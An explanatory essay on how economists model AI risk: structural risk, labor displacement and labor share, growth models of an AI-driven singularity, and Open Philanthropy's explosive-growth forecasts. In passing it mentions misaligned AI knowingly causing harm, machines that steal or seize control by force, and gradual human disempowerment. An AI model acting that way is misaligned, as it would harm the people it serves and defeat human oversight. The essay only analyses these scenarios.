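# Economists and AI Risk: Labor, Growth and the Concentration of Power

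## What is a structural risk, and why does it involve economics?

Writers on AI policy use the term "structural risk" for a harm that comes from the way artificial intelligence (AI) changes incentives and environments, even if no system fails and nobody misuses one. Economists who write about AI risk mostly study harms of this kind. In their models, people can end up worse off because machines do their jobs more cheaply, a handful of firms collect the income, or a government that no longer depends on its citizens' work has less reason to listen to them.

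The term "structural risk" comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an article that Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe published on the website Lawfare in February 2019. Both came to the subject from the study of politics. Zwetsloot was a doctoral student in political science at Yale, and Dafoe, who had worked on the causes of war, directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford.

### Accident, misuse and structure

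In 2019, people who worked on AI policy usually divided the dangers of AI into accident risk and misuse risk. Accident risk is the risk of harm from AI that behaves in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Misuse risk comes from people who use AI to do harm, for example by faking a video of a politician. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and so to remedies that act on that step, such as better engineering, ethical guidelines and punishing the culprit.

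Their counterexample is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent account, interlocking timetables meant that governments had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis among largely defensive, uncertain states into a general war. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, but the example illustrates the point either way, because the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

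To tell when structure matters, the two authors ask whether the risk would change if one agent behaved differently. A more careful engineer may prevent an accident, and stopping a criminal prevents misuse. In many situations, though, the level of risk would stay about the same whatever any one person did. They compare these situations to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep can be more useful than asking which skier set it off.

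The article then covers how AI affects structure and how structure affects AI. In the first case, if AI helps a state track its rival's submarines and missiles, the rival can no longer count on its ability to retaliate, and both have reason to escalate early in a crisis. A resulting war might not involve any AI weapons. An example of the second case is the Uber self-driving car that killed someone in early 2018. Commentators blamed its vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors, at a time when a new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

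Zwetsloot and Dafoe write mostly about security and discuss economic effects in only one sentence. They list monopolistic markets, "if AI leads to increasing returns to scale" (if bigger firms can produce more cheaply), and labor displacement, if AI makes it more attractive to substitute capital for labor, among the effects of AI on structure. They also call for more social scientists and historians in AI policy, who are used to explaining bad outcomes that nobody wanted. They add that social scientists had been slow to take an interest, "with some notable exceptions, especially within economics."

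Economists were well prepared to study structural risks because they often study the situation the one-agent test describes. In a competitive market, no single buyer or seller can move the price. If one firm refuses on principle to replace its staff with software, its rivals automate and undercut it, and the market wage ends up roughly where it would have been anyway.

The abstract of *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), a research agenda for the field, lists labor displacement, inequality and "an oligopolistic global market structure" first among the risks, ahead of totalitarianism and strategic instability. Dafoe argues that digital products cost little to copy, which lets the best product take most of a market, and that AI widens the range of products firms can make digital. Dafoe also argues that AI will displace middle-class jobs, and that on the trends of the time the replacement jobs paid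 less. Workers' share of national income was already falling, and Dafoe expected it to become ever smaller with human-level AI. Because capital is distributed more unequally than the ability to work, that shift raises inequality.

Dafoe describes a loop in which good AI attracts customers, whose data improve the AI. Combined with high fixed costs and low marginal costs, this loop could let a few companies capture most of the value worldwide. Governments would then compete for a share of the proceeds. If they tried to tax AI companies to pay for retraining and redistribution, the companies might move, and countries might cut taxes to attract them. Dafoe leaves open whether AI businesses are too tied to particular places for that to happen. His agenda cites economists for several of these steps: Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on income distribution, and Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and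 Charles Jones on growth.

The agenda gives these worries less weight than its abstract suggests. Its four sources of catastrophic risk are robust totalitarianism, great-power war, superhuman AI that does not share human values, and competition that erodes what people care about. Inequality and unemployment are not among them. Dafoe also notes that questions about domestic politics, including inequality, matter less if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any work a person can, arrives within ten years. A later overview chapter, Dafoe (2022), gives these worries more weight. The first of its four clusters of extreme risk is "Inequality, turbulence, and authoritarianism", which starts from a declining labor share.

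### A class of risks or a way of looking at them?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote about a structural *perspective*, which other writers soon turned into a third category of risk, alongside accidents and misuse. The legal paper *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) lists all three. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, divides structural risks into subtypes according to whether they begin in social structures, in AI systems or in feedback between them.

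*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, by Whittlestone and a co-author, argues against this use. It holds that the Uber crash was partly an accident and partly the product of bad incentives, so it belongs under both headings. For the same reason, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential) is structural, only how much incentives contribute to a given danger. The post still considers two groupings useful: AI risks with structural causes, and harms that AI makes more likely but need not directly involve it, such as monopoly. One of the two writers was more critical of the whole idea in a later comment, arguing that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, usually in some mixture, and that the extra abstraction mostly confuses people.

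In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the AI researcher David Krueger claims that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, as with climate change. The *Clarifications* post rules out this kind of claim. Krueger reasons that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but people are selfish enough to risk it for a large personal benefit. In his view, "accident" makes the result sound unforeseeable, and "misuse" makes it sound like the work of a supervillain. In the replies, Rohin Shah said that "structural" excuses people more than "accident" does, because it suggests that no one in particular was in the wrong. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep a way to distinguish an AI that kills people against its operators' wishes from one that does so on their orders.

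*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's safety work, and Dafoe is among the co-authors. It splits the old accident category into mistakes and misalignment. Mistakes are harms that a system causes without realizing it. Misalignment generally means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, but DeepMind defines it as a system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. The paper defines structural risks as harms that arise from interactions among many people, organizations or AI systems, and that changing one person's behavior, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented. Shah and colleagues say that their areas of risk overlap and are "not a categorization". They leave structural risks out of scope because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions,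 which a developer is badly placed to provide.

The dispute matters little for the economic risks, because mass displacement and monopoly can happen without an accident or a malicious actor and so count as structural on either reading. In practice, the label is useful for marking the risks a company leaves to others. Governments have been more willing to take up these risks, often under the name "systemic". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and puts labor-market impacts first among the systemic ones. The economist Daron Acemoglu is one of the report's senior advisers.

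### An economy with two inputs

In slides for a talk to machine-learning researchers, Dafoe wrote that mass displacement is a threat "if AI substitutes, rather than complements, labor". A toy economy shows how much this condition matters.

Suppose 100 workers and 100 machines produce 1,000 units of goods a year, according to the formula

$$Y = A\left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

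where $Y$ is output, $K$ the number of machines, $L$ the number of workers, and $A = 10$. A formula that gives output from the amounts of the inputs is a production function. One more worker would add about 5 units, and this is labor's marginal product. In a competitive market employers pay that much and no more, so the wage is 5, the workers together earn 500, and the labor share (the fraction of income that goes to workers) is 50%. The machines' owners get the other half.

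The multiplier $A$ stands for total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of inputs. If AI only doubled $A$, output and wages would both double and the labor share would stay at 50%. *AI and the Economy* (2026) treats AI both as a source of such productivity growth and as a new form of capital, which means more $K$. The effect of more $K$ on workers depends on $\rho$, which sets the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other. In the next example, the number of machines rises from 100 to 400 while the number of workers stays at 100.

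| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Wage | Labor share | Earnings per machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,600 | 12.8 | 80% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 10 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2,250 | 7.5 | 33% | 3.75 |
| infinite | 2,500 | 5 | 20% | 5 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the machines need people to run them and there are too few people, so wages rise sharply. An elasticity of 1 gives the Cobb-Douglas function, long a standard choice in growth theory. As *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains, its exponents fix the income shares, whatever happens to technology. An economist who assumes this function therefore rules out a falling labor share from the start. At an elasticity of 2, the wage still rises by half, but the labor share drops to a third. In the last row, a machine does exactly what a worker does, output grows two and a half times, and the wage does not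 change.

The wage does not fall in any of these rows. It can fall only if workers and machines compete for something else in short supply, such as land or energy. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) surveys much richer models and reaches a similar result. Full automation of production would dramatically raise growth and lower the labor share, but wages may rise or fall, depending partly on natural resources.

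Much therefore depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and labor, which economists have not yet established. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models developing economies, treats this elasticity as its key parameter and cautions that existing estimates are for traditional capital. The elasticity may also change over time. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that AI will first be a tool that complements human thinking, then replace people in some tasks while complementing them in others, and finally replace them in all essential tasks.

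That last stage is close to what economic models usually mean by AGI, which is AI able to do all economically valuable work, given enough compute (the computing capacity that trains and runs it). Engineers use a different threshold. Shah and colleagues plan for systems that match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They also cite a forecast whose definition of AGI requires the machine to do the work for no more than a human would cost. That requirement is essential for wages, because a machine that can do a job but costs more than a person displaces nobody. Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, as AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Dafoe uses the term more loosely, for AI that could bring "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power".

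Economic rent is income above what it takes to keep an input in use, and it often comes from scarcity or market power. In the earlier example of 100 machines, with an elasticity of 1, each machine earns 5 a year. If a machine costs 2.5 a year to build, power and replace, the other 2.5 is rent, which comes to 250 across all the machines. If anyone may build machines, people will do so until there are 400 and each earns only its cost, by which point the wage has doubled from 5 to 10. If one firm controls the supply, it maximizes its profit by stopping at 100, so it keeps the 250 and the wage stays at 5.

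### From wages to political leverage

The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson combined these ideas in *The Turing Trap* (2022), which argues that people remain indispensable when AI augments them but lose "economic and political bargaining power" when it imitates them. This could happen without misalignment, even if the machines do exactly what their owners want. The argument depends on four claims, each of which could be false independently of the others.

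The first claim is that AI replaces labor instead of making it more valuable. The historical evidence is mostly against this, as Brynjolfsson concedes: median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820, and 60% of people work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. In a study of 950 occupations, Brynjolfsson and two co-authors found none in which machine learning could do every task, though the study predates today's AI systems. Brynjolfsson worries that technologists, managers and policy-makers have excessive incentives to automate. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) rejects this framing and calls the distinction between automation and augmentation vague and "empirically undertested".

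The next claim is that if AI replaces labor, wages no longer rise with output. The bottom row of the table shows an extreme case, in which the economy grows by 150% and a worker's pay stays the same.

The income must then go to the owners of machines. The gains would be spread widely if many people held shares or a tax funded a dividend for everyone, but concentrated if a few firms collected rents.

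The last claim is that citizens lose their leverage when their work is no longer needed. Brynjolfsson grants that the output of a fully automated economy could be shared widely, but the recipients would have little power to stop anyone from changing the terms. The reasoning comes from the economics of incomplete contracts, in which whoever controls an indispensable asset can demand income and a say in decisions. For most people that asset has been the knowledge in their heads, which nobody else can own. Once machines hold that knowledge, it can be bought and accumulated like any other property. Later writers extend this worry from workers to whole societies. They call it gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation.

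## What did growth economists say about an AI-driven singularity from 2015 to 2021?

The toy economy in the previous section shows what 300 extra machines do to output and wages at one point in time, but leaves out who builds the machines and how fast. If machines can build more machines, or do the research that improves them, growth can become self-reinforcing. Futurists call the extreme case a singularity. In the versions that the mathematician I. J. Good and the writer Vernor Vinge made famous, an AI redesigns itself until it far surpasses human thought. Economists recast the idea in terms of growth rates, asking what would make output accelerate without limit and whether there is any sign of this in the data.

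### Hanson's early model

Robin Hanson modeled AI-driven growth long before most economists took an interest in it. In 1998, while at Berkeley's School of Public Health, he announced a first draft, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists. The later version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), starts from a standard growth model in which output depends on labor, computers and all other capital, and adds the assumption that a capable enough computer counts as labor.

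Computer prices in the model halve every two years. At first a machine worker costs more than it could earn, so nobody builds one. Ordinary computers make people more productive, and wages rise with output. Once the machine is cheap enough, investors build as many as they can profitably employ. The steady growth rate is

$$g_Y = \frac{g_A + \alpha\, g_H + \gamma\, d}{1-\beta-\gamma}$$

where $g_A$ is general technical progress (1% a year), $g_H$ is population growth (1.5%) and $d$ is the rate at which computers get cheaper (about 35%). The exponents $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ measure the importance of labor, other capital and computers. Hanson sets them at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02, so the numerator is 2.1%, the denominator is 0.48 and the economy grows by 4.3% a year.

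When machines take over labor's role, the 0.25 moves from $\alpha$ to $\gamma$. The numerator rises to 10.4%, because computers improve much faster than the population grows. The denominator falls to 0.23, because the economy can now produce workers out of its own output. Growth rises to 45% a year, so output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

Wages then fall as fast as computer prices do, perhaps below what a person needs to live on. People who own a fixed share of the capital still get much richer. If customers insist on human service in some jobs, and the work reserved for people has an exponent of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months and wages rise with it instead.

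Hanson considered these figures conservative because he calculated them on the assumption that faster growth does not speed up technical progress. In a variant where technology improves with production experience, cutting labor's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, the model no longer has a steady growth rate.

Hanson noted that there seemed to be very little research on the question, and his paper prompted little more. It remained a working paper, and Philippe Aghion and two co-authors did not cite it when they wrote the best-known later treatment sixteen years afterwards.

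### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist best known for models of climate change, brought the subject to a mainstream journal. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2021), which had circulated since 2015, describes two ways computing could speed up the whole economy.

One route to a singularity depends on consumers shifting their spending toward goods that get cheaper. Suppose output of information goods grows by 10% a year and output of everything else by 1%. Overall growth is the average of the two, weighted by spending. If people readily switch to cheaper goods, information goods take up a growing share of spending, and overall growth rises toward 10%. If they don't, falling prices shrink that share, and overall growth falls toward 1%. Nordhaus found that spending had not shifted toward the products whose prices fell fastest, and rejected this route.

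The other route is through supply, as firms switch from labor to information capital. Hanson's blog post *Failed Singularity Model* describes one of Nordhaus's simulations, in which the number of workers is constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labor and information capital is 1.25. Capital's share of income rises and growth accelerates, even though the pace of innovation stays constant. This happens slowly because, at that elasticity, effective capital per worker must grow 32-fold to double the ratio of capital income to labor income.

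An economy on this path should show six signs, which Nordhaus looked for in the US record.

| Expected sign | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It slowed | Failed |
| Capital's share of income rises toward 100% | It rose slowly | Passed |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster | Outside computing, prices fell slowly | Failed |
| Capital grows relative to output | The ratio fell slightly | Failed |
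| Information makes up more of the capital stock | Its share rose slowly | Passed |
| Wage growth speeds up | It slowed | Failed |

Even the two signs that passed were moving too slowly for a singularity to be close. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about the tests, sums up the result as "not before 2100". In the 2025 revision of their survey of growth models, Trammell and Korinek report that more recent data do not change Nordhaus's conclusions.

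These six tests are good at detecting a gradual approach to a singularity, in which capital already replaces labor rather easily and its share of income drifts upward. They would miss the transition in Hanson's simplest model, where income shares are constant and growth stays at 4.3% until a machine worker becomes cheaper than a person. Even a year before that point, the tests would show no sign of a singularity. Trammell and Korinek make a similar point about an acceleration that starts in research. The theory predicts little advance warning in economic statistics, so a lack of warning there cannot refute it.

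### Weak links

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, offer a reason why spectacular progress in computing can leave growth almost unchanged. They treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that began more than 200 years ago, and divide production into a continuum of tasks:

$$Y = A\left(\int_0^1 X_i^{\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho<0$$

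Here $X_i$ is the amount of task $i$ that gets done, and $\rho$ works as it did in the two-input economy, so a negative value means an elasticity of substitution below one. People can do any task, but machines can do only the automated ones, which make up a share $b$. If $K$ machines spread evenly over the automated tasks and $L$ workers over the rest, output is

$$Y = A\left[b\left(\frac{K}{b}\right)^{\rho} + (1-b)\left(\frac{L}{1-b}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

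An economy with only two tasks shows why the sign of $\rho$ matters so much. Call them computing and nursing, give them equal importance, and start both at a level of 1, so that output is also 1. With an elasticity of 0.5 ($\rho=-1$), the formula reduces to

$$Y = \frac{2}{1/X_1 + 1/X_2}$$

If computing improves a thousandfold while nursing stays the same, output rises from 1 to 2/(0.001 + 1), or 1.998, which is just short of double. Most of that gain comes from the first tenfold improvement.

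| Elasticity of substitution | Output after a 10-fold improvement | Output after a 1,000-fold improvement | Computing's final share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 50% |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 97% |

The last column of the top row is an example of Baumol's cost disease. In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slow ones, such as live entertainment, take up more of it. When computing becomes nearly free and people want only a limited amount of it, almost all their money goes to nurses. Growth then depends on nursing or, as Aghion and colleagues put it, on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

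Moving people between tasks helps somewhat. If the same workers can do either job, most of them can leave computing for nursing, and output reaches 3.8 instead of 2. Even if computing became infinitely productive, output could not exceed 4.

Automation likewise concentrates people on the remaining tasks. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy that automates a constant fraction of its remaining human tasks every year. The automated share approaches 100%, yet growth settles at a steady rate and workers still receive about two-thirds of all income, because the few tasks they do are essential and scarce. This outcome requires that automation be the only form of technical progress and that it not outpace investment by too much. If the machines also keep improving, growth, capital's share of income, or both will usually rise.

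### Two kinds of explosion

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of singularity. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at any date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Trammell and Korinek point out that basic physics rules out both a Type II explosion and endless exponential growth. The practical question is whether the economy could follow such a path for a while, until it runs short of a resource such as land or energy.

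Full automation of production is enough for Type I, provided that technology keeps improving. Labor drops out of the production function, which becomes $Y = AK$, and the growth rate is

$$g_Y = g + sA - \delta$$

where $g$ is the growth rate of $A$, $s$ the share of income that people invest and $\delta$ the rate at which machines wear out. Suppose that each machine makes goods worth half its own value every year, people invest 20% of income, 5% of machines wear out and $A$ grows by 2% a year. The economy then grows by 7%. After 35 years $A$ has doubled and growth is 17%; after 70 years it is 37%.

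A Type II explosion requires new ideas to feed back into research. If machines do all the research, and better technology yields more machines, a simplified version of the process is

$$\dot{A} = c\,A^{1+\phi}$$

where $\dot{A}$ is the yearly increase in productivity. The parameter $\phi$ measures how far existing knowledge helps or hinders further discovery. If it is negative, ideas get harder to find and growth slows down. At zero, growth is steady. Any positive value leads to infinity. With $\phi = 0.5$ and growth of 2% at the start, growth reaches 4% after 50 years, 20% after 90 and 200% after 99, and productivity is infinite in year 100.

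Automation need not be complete. With an elasticity of exactly one, the Cobb-Douglas case, Aghion and colleagues show that a Type II explosion can occur when machines do a share $\alpha$ of production tasks and a share $\beta$ of research tasks, as long as

$$\beta > (1-\alpha)(1-\phi)$$

This form assumes that doubling $A$ doubles output. Half of each would be enough if $\phi$ were 0.5. Philip Trammell found and corrected an error in the published proof. Charles Jones's annotated copy of the chapter also links to a proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which Jones calls elegant.

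The condition is much harder to meet with realistic numbers. Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors estimated how quickly ideas have been getting harder to find in the US economy, and their figure corresponds to a $\phi$ of about −2 if doubling research effort doubles discoveries. Even with fully automated research, machines would then have to do more than two-thirds of production to meet the condition. With an elasticity below one, a single essential task that only people can do prevents either kind of explosion.

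Even if machines could do everything, good ideas may run out, since a cleverer researcher "would not change what is in the pond", as Aghion and colleagues put it. Physical laws would also remain an obstacle. The fastest computer of 2016 did about 100 billion times as many operations a second as the Colossus of 1943, but the efficiency of power plants has improved modestly, and thermodynamics limits further gains. A superintelligent AI would therefore transform the economy only if it could also find ways to speed up physical work.

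The chapter's appendix describes a less obvious obstacle. Suppose that each innovation has two stages and AI speeds up only the first. New products then replace old ones so quickly that nobody profits for long from completing the second stage. People stop doing that work, and growth gradually stops.

Charles Jones has since kept to a similar position. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), he considers it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will speed up US growth, which has averaged about 2% a year for 150 years, but he expects weak links to slow the acceleration. People are not 100 million times more productive than in the 1970s, even though they have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks.

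### Production, research or both

By 2020 there were enough models for Trammell and Korinek to survey them for readers from both economics and AI. The current version of the survey groups the models by what AI automates. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy drew on these models for its forecasts.

| What AI automates | Further condition | Long-run growth | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Natural resources do not hold it back | Keeps accelerating (Type I) | Falls to zero |
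| Production | Resources keep a fixed share of income | Faster but steady | Falls to zero |
| Research | Ideas soon get harder to find | Faster but steady | Probably stays positive |
| Research | Ideas stay easy enough to find | Type II explosion | Probably stays positive |
| Research | Experiments must happen one after another | Faster, up to a ceiling | Probably stays positive |
| Research | Innovators are replaced too quickly to profit | Could go either way | Probably stays positive |
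| Both | Almost any | Type II explosion | Falls to zero |

The results for production are the most dependable, because labor is what limits growth today. People can save and build more machines but cannot quickly produce more workers. Natural resources would limit growth less than one might expect, since they receive under 5% of income. If that share stayed at 5% and machines took the other 95%, technical progress of 1% a year would support growth of 20% a year, compared with 1.5% now.

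The effect of automating research is harder to predict. If people still do the production, the estimate by Bloom and colleagues implies that long-run growth would rise only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. But returns to research have been about fifteen times as high in semiconductors, and growth could easily become explosive in an economy that depended on chips alone. Trammell and Korinek also expect a burst of progress in the meantime. If AI software matched the human brain in ability and efficiency, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The burst might be temporary, but its effects could be permanent if it sped up the development of machines that automate production.

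Steering technology away from this outcome would be difficult, because rising wages eventually make even expensive robots worth building. Trammell and Korinek infer that fast growth with a collapsing labor share will probably arrive at some point, whether or not current data suggest it is close.

### Machines as inputs

The dangers discussed in this literature mostly concern income. Hanson warned that wages might fall below subsistence. Aghion and colleagues suggest that poor countries could fall further behind if they cannot afford the best machines. They also discuss how AI makes it easier for employers to monitor staff, but they do not consider catastrophe. They model AI as capital, which is allocated wherever it is most productive. One of their examples includes a superintelligence, which they represent as a productivity level that raises itself and has no aims of its own.

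Hanson came closer to treating machines as agents. The machine intelligences in the 2001 paper form a population, and their consumption per head falls as their numbers grow. They may be owned, or they may be autonomous and repay the cost of their creation from their wages. When a reader of the 1998 draft asked why it assumed a state of slavery, Hanson (1998) replied on the list that it did not, and that the results were the same either way. This is a strength of the model for studying wages, but it also means that the machines repay their debts and respect other people's property, so the model leaves out machines that steal or take control by force. Critics later accused economists in general of this kind of omission, saying that they overlook AI agency.

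Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the most prominent writers on the danger of superintelligent AI, took part in the same discussion. Yudkowsky (1998) set aside his own objections and recommended Mark Gubrud's paper on nanotechnology and international security, which he thought Hanson might find more convincing because it used much the same assumptions.

The 2025 revision of Trammell and Korinek's survey includes a paragraph on dangerous AI that describes an existential catastrophe as perhaps the most extreme economic transformation, in which all economic activity stops. Each route to faster growth also has its own danger. If AI automates only research, it could advance very fast before anything shows up in economic statistics. Automated factories would let AI systems act on the physical world without human help.

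## How did explosive growth become part of the case for AI risk?

The growth models described so far show what would happen if machines could do people's work, but few of them give a probability or a date. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), which funded much of the early work on AI safety, wanted both because it had to choose between causes as different as farm animal welfare, pandemics and AI. The case for spending on AI was stronger the larger AI's effects would be and the sooner they would come.

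In 2016, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky proposed defining transformative AI by comparison with the Industrial Revolution. This definition does not specify what the AI can do, but forecasters still need a way to measure a change that large. His colleague Ajeya Cotra used economic growth, and in a 2020 draft report she defined transformative AI as AI that makes gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, grow by 20–30% annually. That is about ten times today's rate. Growth had risen roughly tenfold once before, from about 0.3% a year in 1400 to 3% in 1900.

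Cotra put the probability of such AI at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Two other researchers at Open Philanthropy looked into whether economics gave strong grounds for expecting 3% growth until 2100, because if it did, those estimates had to be wrong.

### A curve that reaches infinity

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman studied estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. The series begins with 4 million people each living on $400 a year, in 1990 dollars, and ends in 2019 with output of $73.6 trillion. The early figures are rough, but most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800, so researchers can estimate output from population.

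Constant growth fits these data badly, because the economy has tended to grow faster the larger it became. A curve that depends on the time remaining before 2047 fits much better. The values Roodman gives for it correspond roughly to

$$Y_t = \frac{30.7}{(2047-t)^{1.79}}$$

where $Y_t$ is output in year $t$, in quadrillions of dollars. The growth rate is then 1.79 divided by the number of years left, which makes 6% a year with 28 years to go, 18% with ten and 179% with one. In 2047 output becomes infinite.

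History also has shocks, such as the Black Death, so Roodman added randomness to the model, using the kind of calculus used to price options. Each run produces an alternative history. Output explodes before 3000 BCE in one run and has still not exploded by 5000 CE in others. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable. But when he started the fitted model from 2019, the median year of explosion was 2047, give or take 16 years, and the probability of no explosion was 1 in 10<sup>69</sup>.

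A small example shows why growth accelerates when output adds to every input. An economy starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In every generation, each input increases by the amount of the previous generation's output, so each first rises from 1 to 2. Doubling the workers, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to 4. In the next generation each input rises to 6 and output to 36, and in the one after that to 42 and 1,764. Output has grown 4-fold, then 9-fold, then 49-fold. Growth doesn't accelerate this way in the textbook model because that model assumes labor and technology grow at fixed rates, however rich the economy becomes.

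Roodman did not take the date literally. His model predicts the Industrial Revolution poorly. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its predictions. By contrast, growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts. He also recalled that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had fitted a similar curve to population and predicted, evidently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. World population growth instead peaked in 1968.

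Roodman concluded from the infinities in his model that a system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and can collapse as well as explode. He thought AI was the most plausible route to another explosion, though his data include nothing about AI.

Ben Garfinkel, who wrote *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, doubted that a single variable, a noise term and a few stable parameters could describe ten thousand years of economic history. Roodman defended the exercise as an "outside view", a base rate against which to test more detailed expectations. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026), the technical version of the work, tests the expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less as populations stop growing and poor countries catch up. The paper gives the same median year, 2047. These results make a smooth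 slowdown look less certain, but they are weak evidence for any particular decade because the curve has missed in one direction and then the other.

### AI workers in place of people

The more serious problem with extending the curve is that its mechanism stopped working in about 1880. Before then, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. After that, people in rich countries used their higher incomes to live better and had fewer children. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson argues that growth stopped accelerating for this reason and that Roodman's kind of model is therefore unreliable for the present, though AI could make it reliable again.

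People could then spend economic output on computers to run AI workers, whose research would raise output and pay for more AI workers. Davidson illustrates the limit this would remove with the example of handing out laptops. The first billion make people more productive, but after ten billion nobody is left to use the next one. An AI system that could use the laptop itself would remove that limit.

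Davidson set the threshold for explosive growth at 30% a year. At that rate, the economy doubles every two to three years instead of every 20 to 30. Electrification, which took about 70 years in Britain and the United States, would have taken seven at ten times the speed.

Explosive growth may not require full automation. Davidson combined a version of the singularity condition from Aghion and colleagues with the estimate by Bloom and colleagues, and found that growth would accelerate without limit once capital's share exceeded 75% in both production and research. Capital's share was around 40% in 2021. Davidson put limited weight on the 75% threshold because it exists only if the elasticity of substitution is exactly one.

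He reached his overall probability by multiplying three estimates. He gave a 45% chance that a "virtual worker", an AI that can do any remote job as well as a top professional, would arrive by 2080. He gave an 80% chance that such AI would tend to cause explosive growth, and a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck would prevent it. The product is 27%, which he rounded to about 30% after adding a small allowance for other causes. The shorter *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* gives a central estimate of about 25%.

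Davidson was confident only that the probability of explosive growth was "at least 10%", and wrote that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%. He put the chance that income per person would grow by less than 1.5% a year at about 40%, so he considered stagnation more likely than explosive growth. When he adjusted Roodman's model to give more weight to recent slow growth, the median date for the start of explosive growth moved from 2043 to 2093.

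The result was still useful to Open Philanthropy, which had asked whether economics ruled out Cotra's estimates. Davidson concluded that it did not. This is a much weaker claim than saying that economics predicts explosive growth, and it depends on AI forecasts that came from outside economics.

### What the economists objected to

Davidson knew that his view was unusual among economists. In the best survey he could find, every expert thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year to 2100. He suspected that the survey encouraged such answers because it showed respondents only twentieth-century growth figures and did not mention AI. Open Philanthropy asked several economists to review the report and published their comments.

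Benjamin Jones, who had written about weak links with Aghion and Charles Jones, called 30% growth "very unlikely". He found it tenuous to argue that growth could rise tenfold because it had done so before, since the multiple depends on the early growth rate. If early growth was 0.03% instead of 0.3%, the past increase was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the increase was infinite. History does show that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson agreed that this weakened his argument, but replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss 3% growth.

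Jones also worked out what 30% growth a year would require. After 25 years people would be about 700 times richer, whereas Americans today are about 100 times above the starvation threshold after all of human history. This growth would need new equipment and infrastructure, and the owners of the old equipment would lobby to stop it. Many services would not improve much with more machines. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but adding more of them does not get anyone across town sooner. That would take the invention of a faster way to travel, and invention has its own delays. For example, an AI that needs a bigger particle collider to choose between its theories must wait for people or machines to build one.

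Davidson answered that some people already spend more than $1 million a year, while average world income is about $10,000. Bringing everyone up to that level would take 18 years of 30% growth and would not require many new kinds of infrastructure. This is convincing for housing, medicine and teaching, which billions of people lack. It is less convincing at higher levels of spending, because part of what a millionaire buys is a good location and other people's time, which AI cannot multiply a hundredfold.

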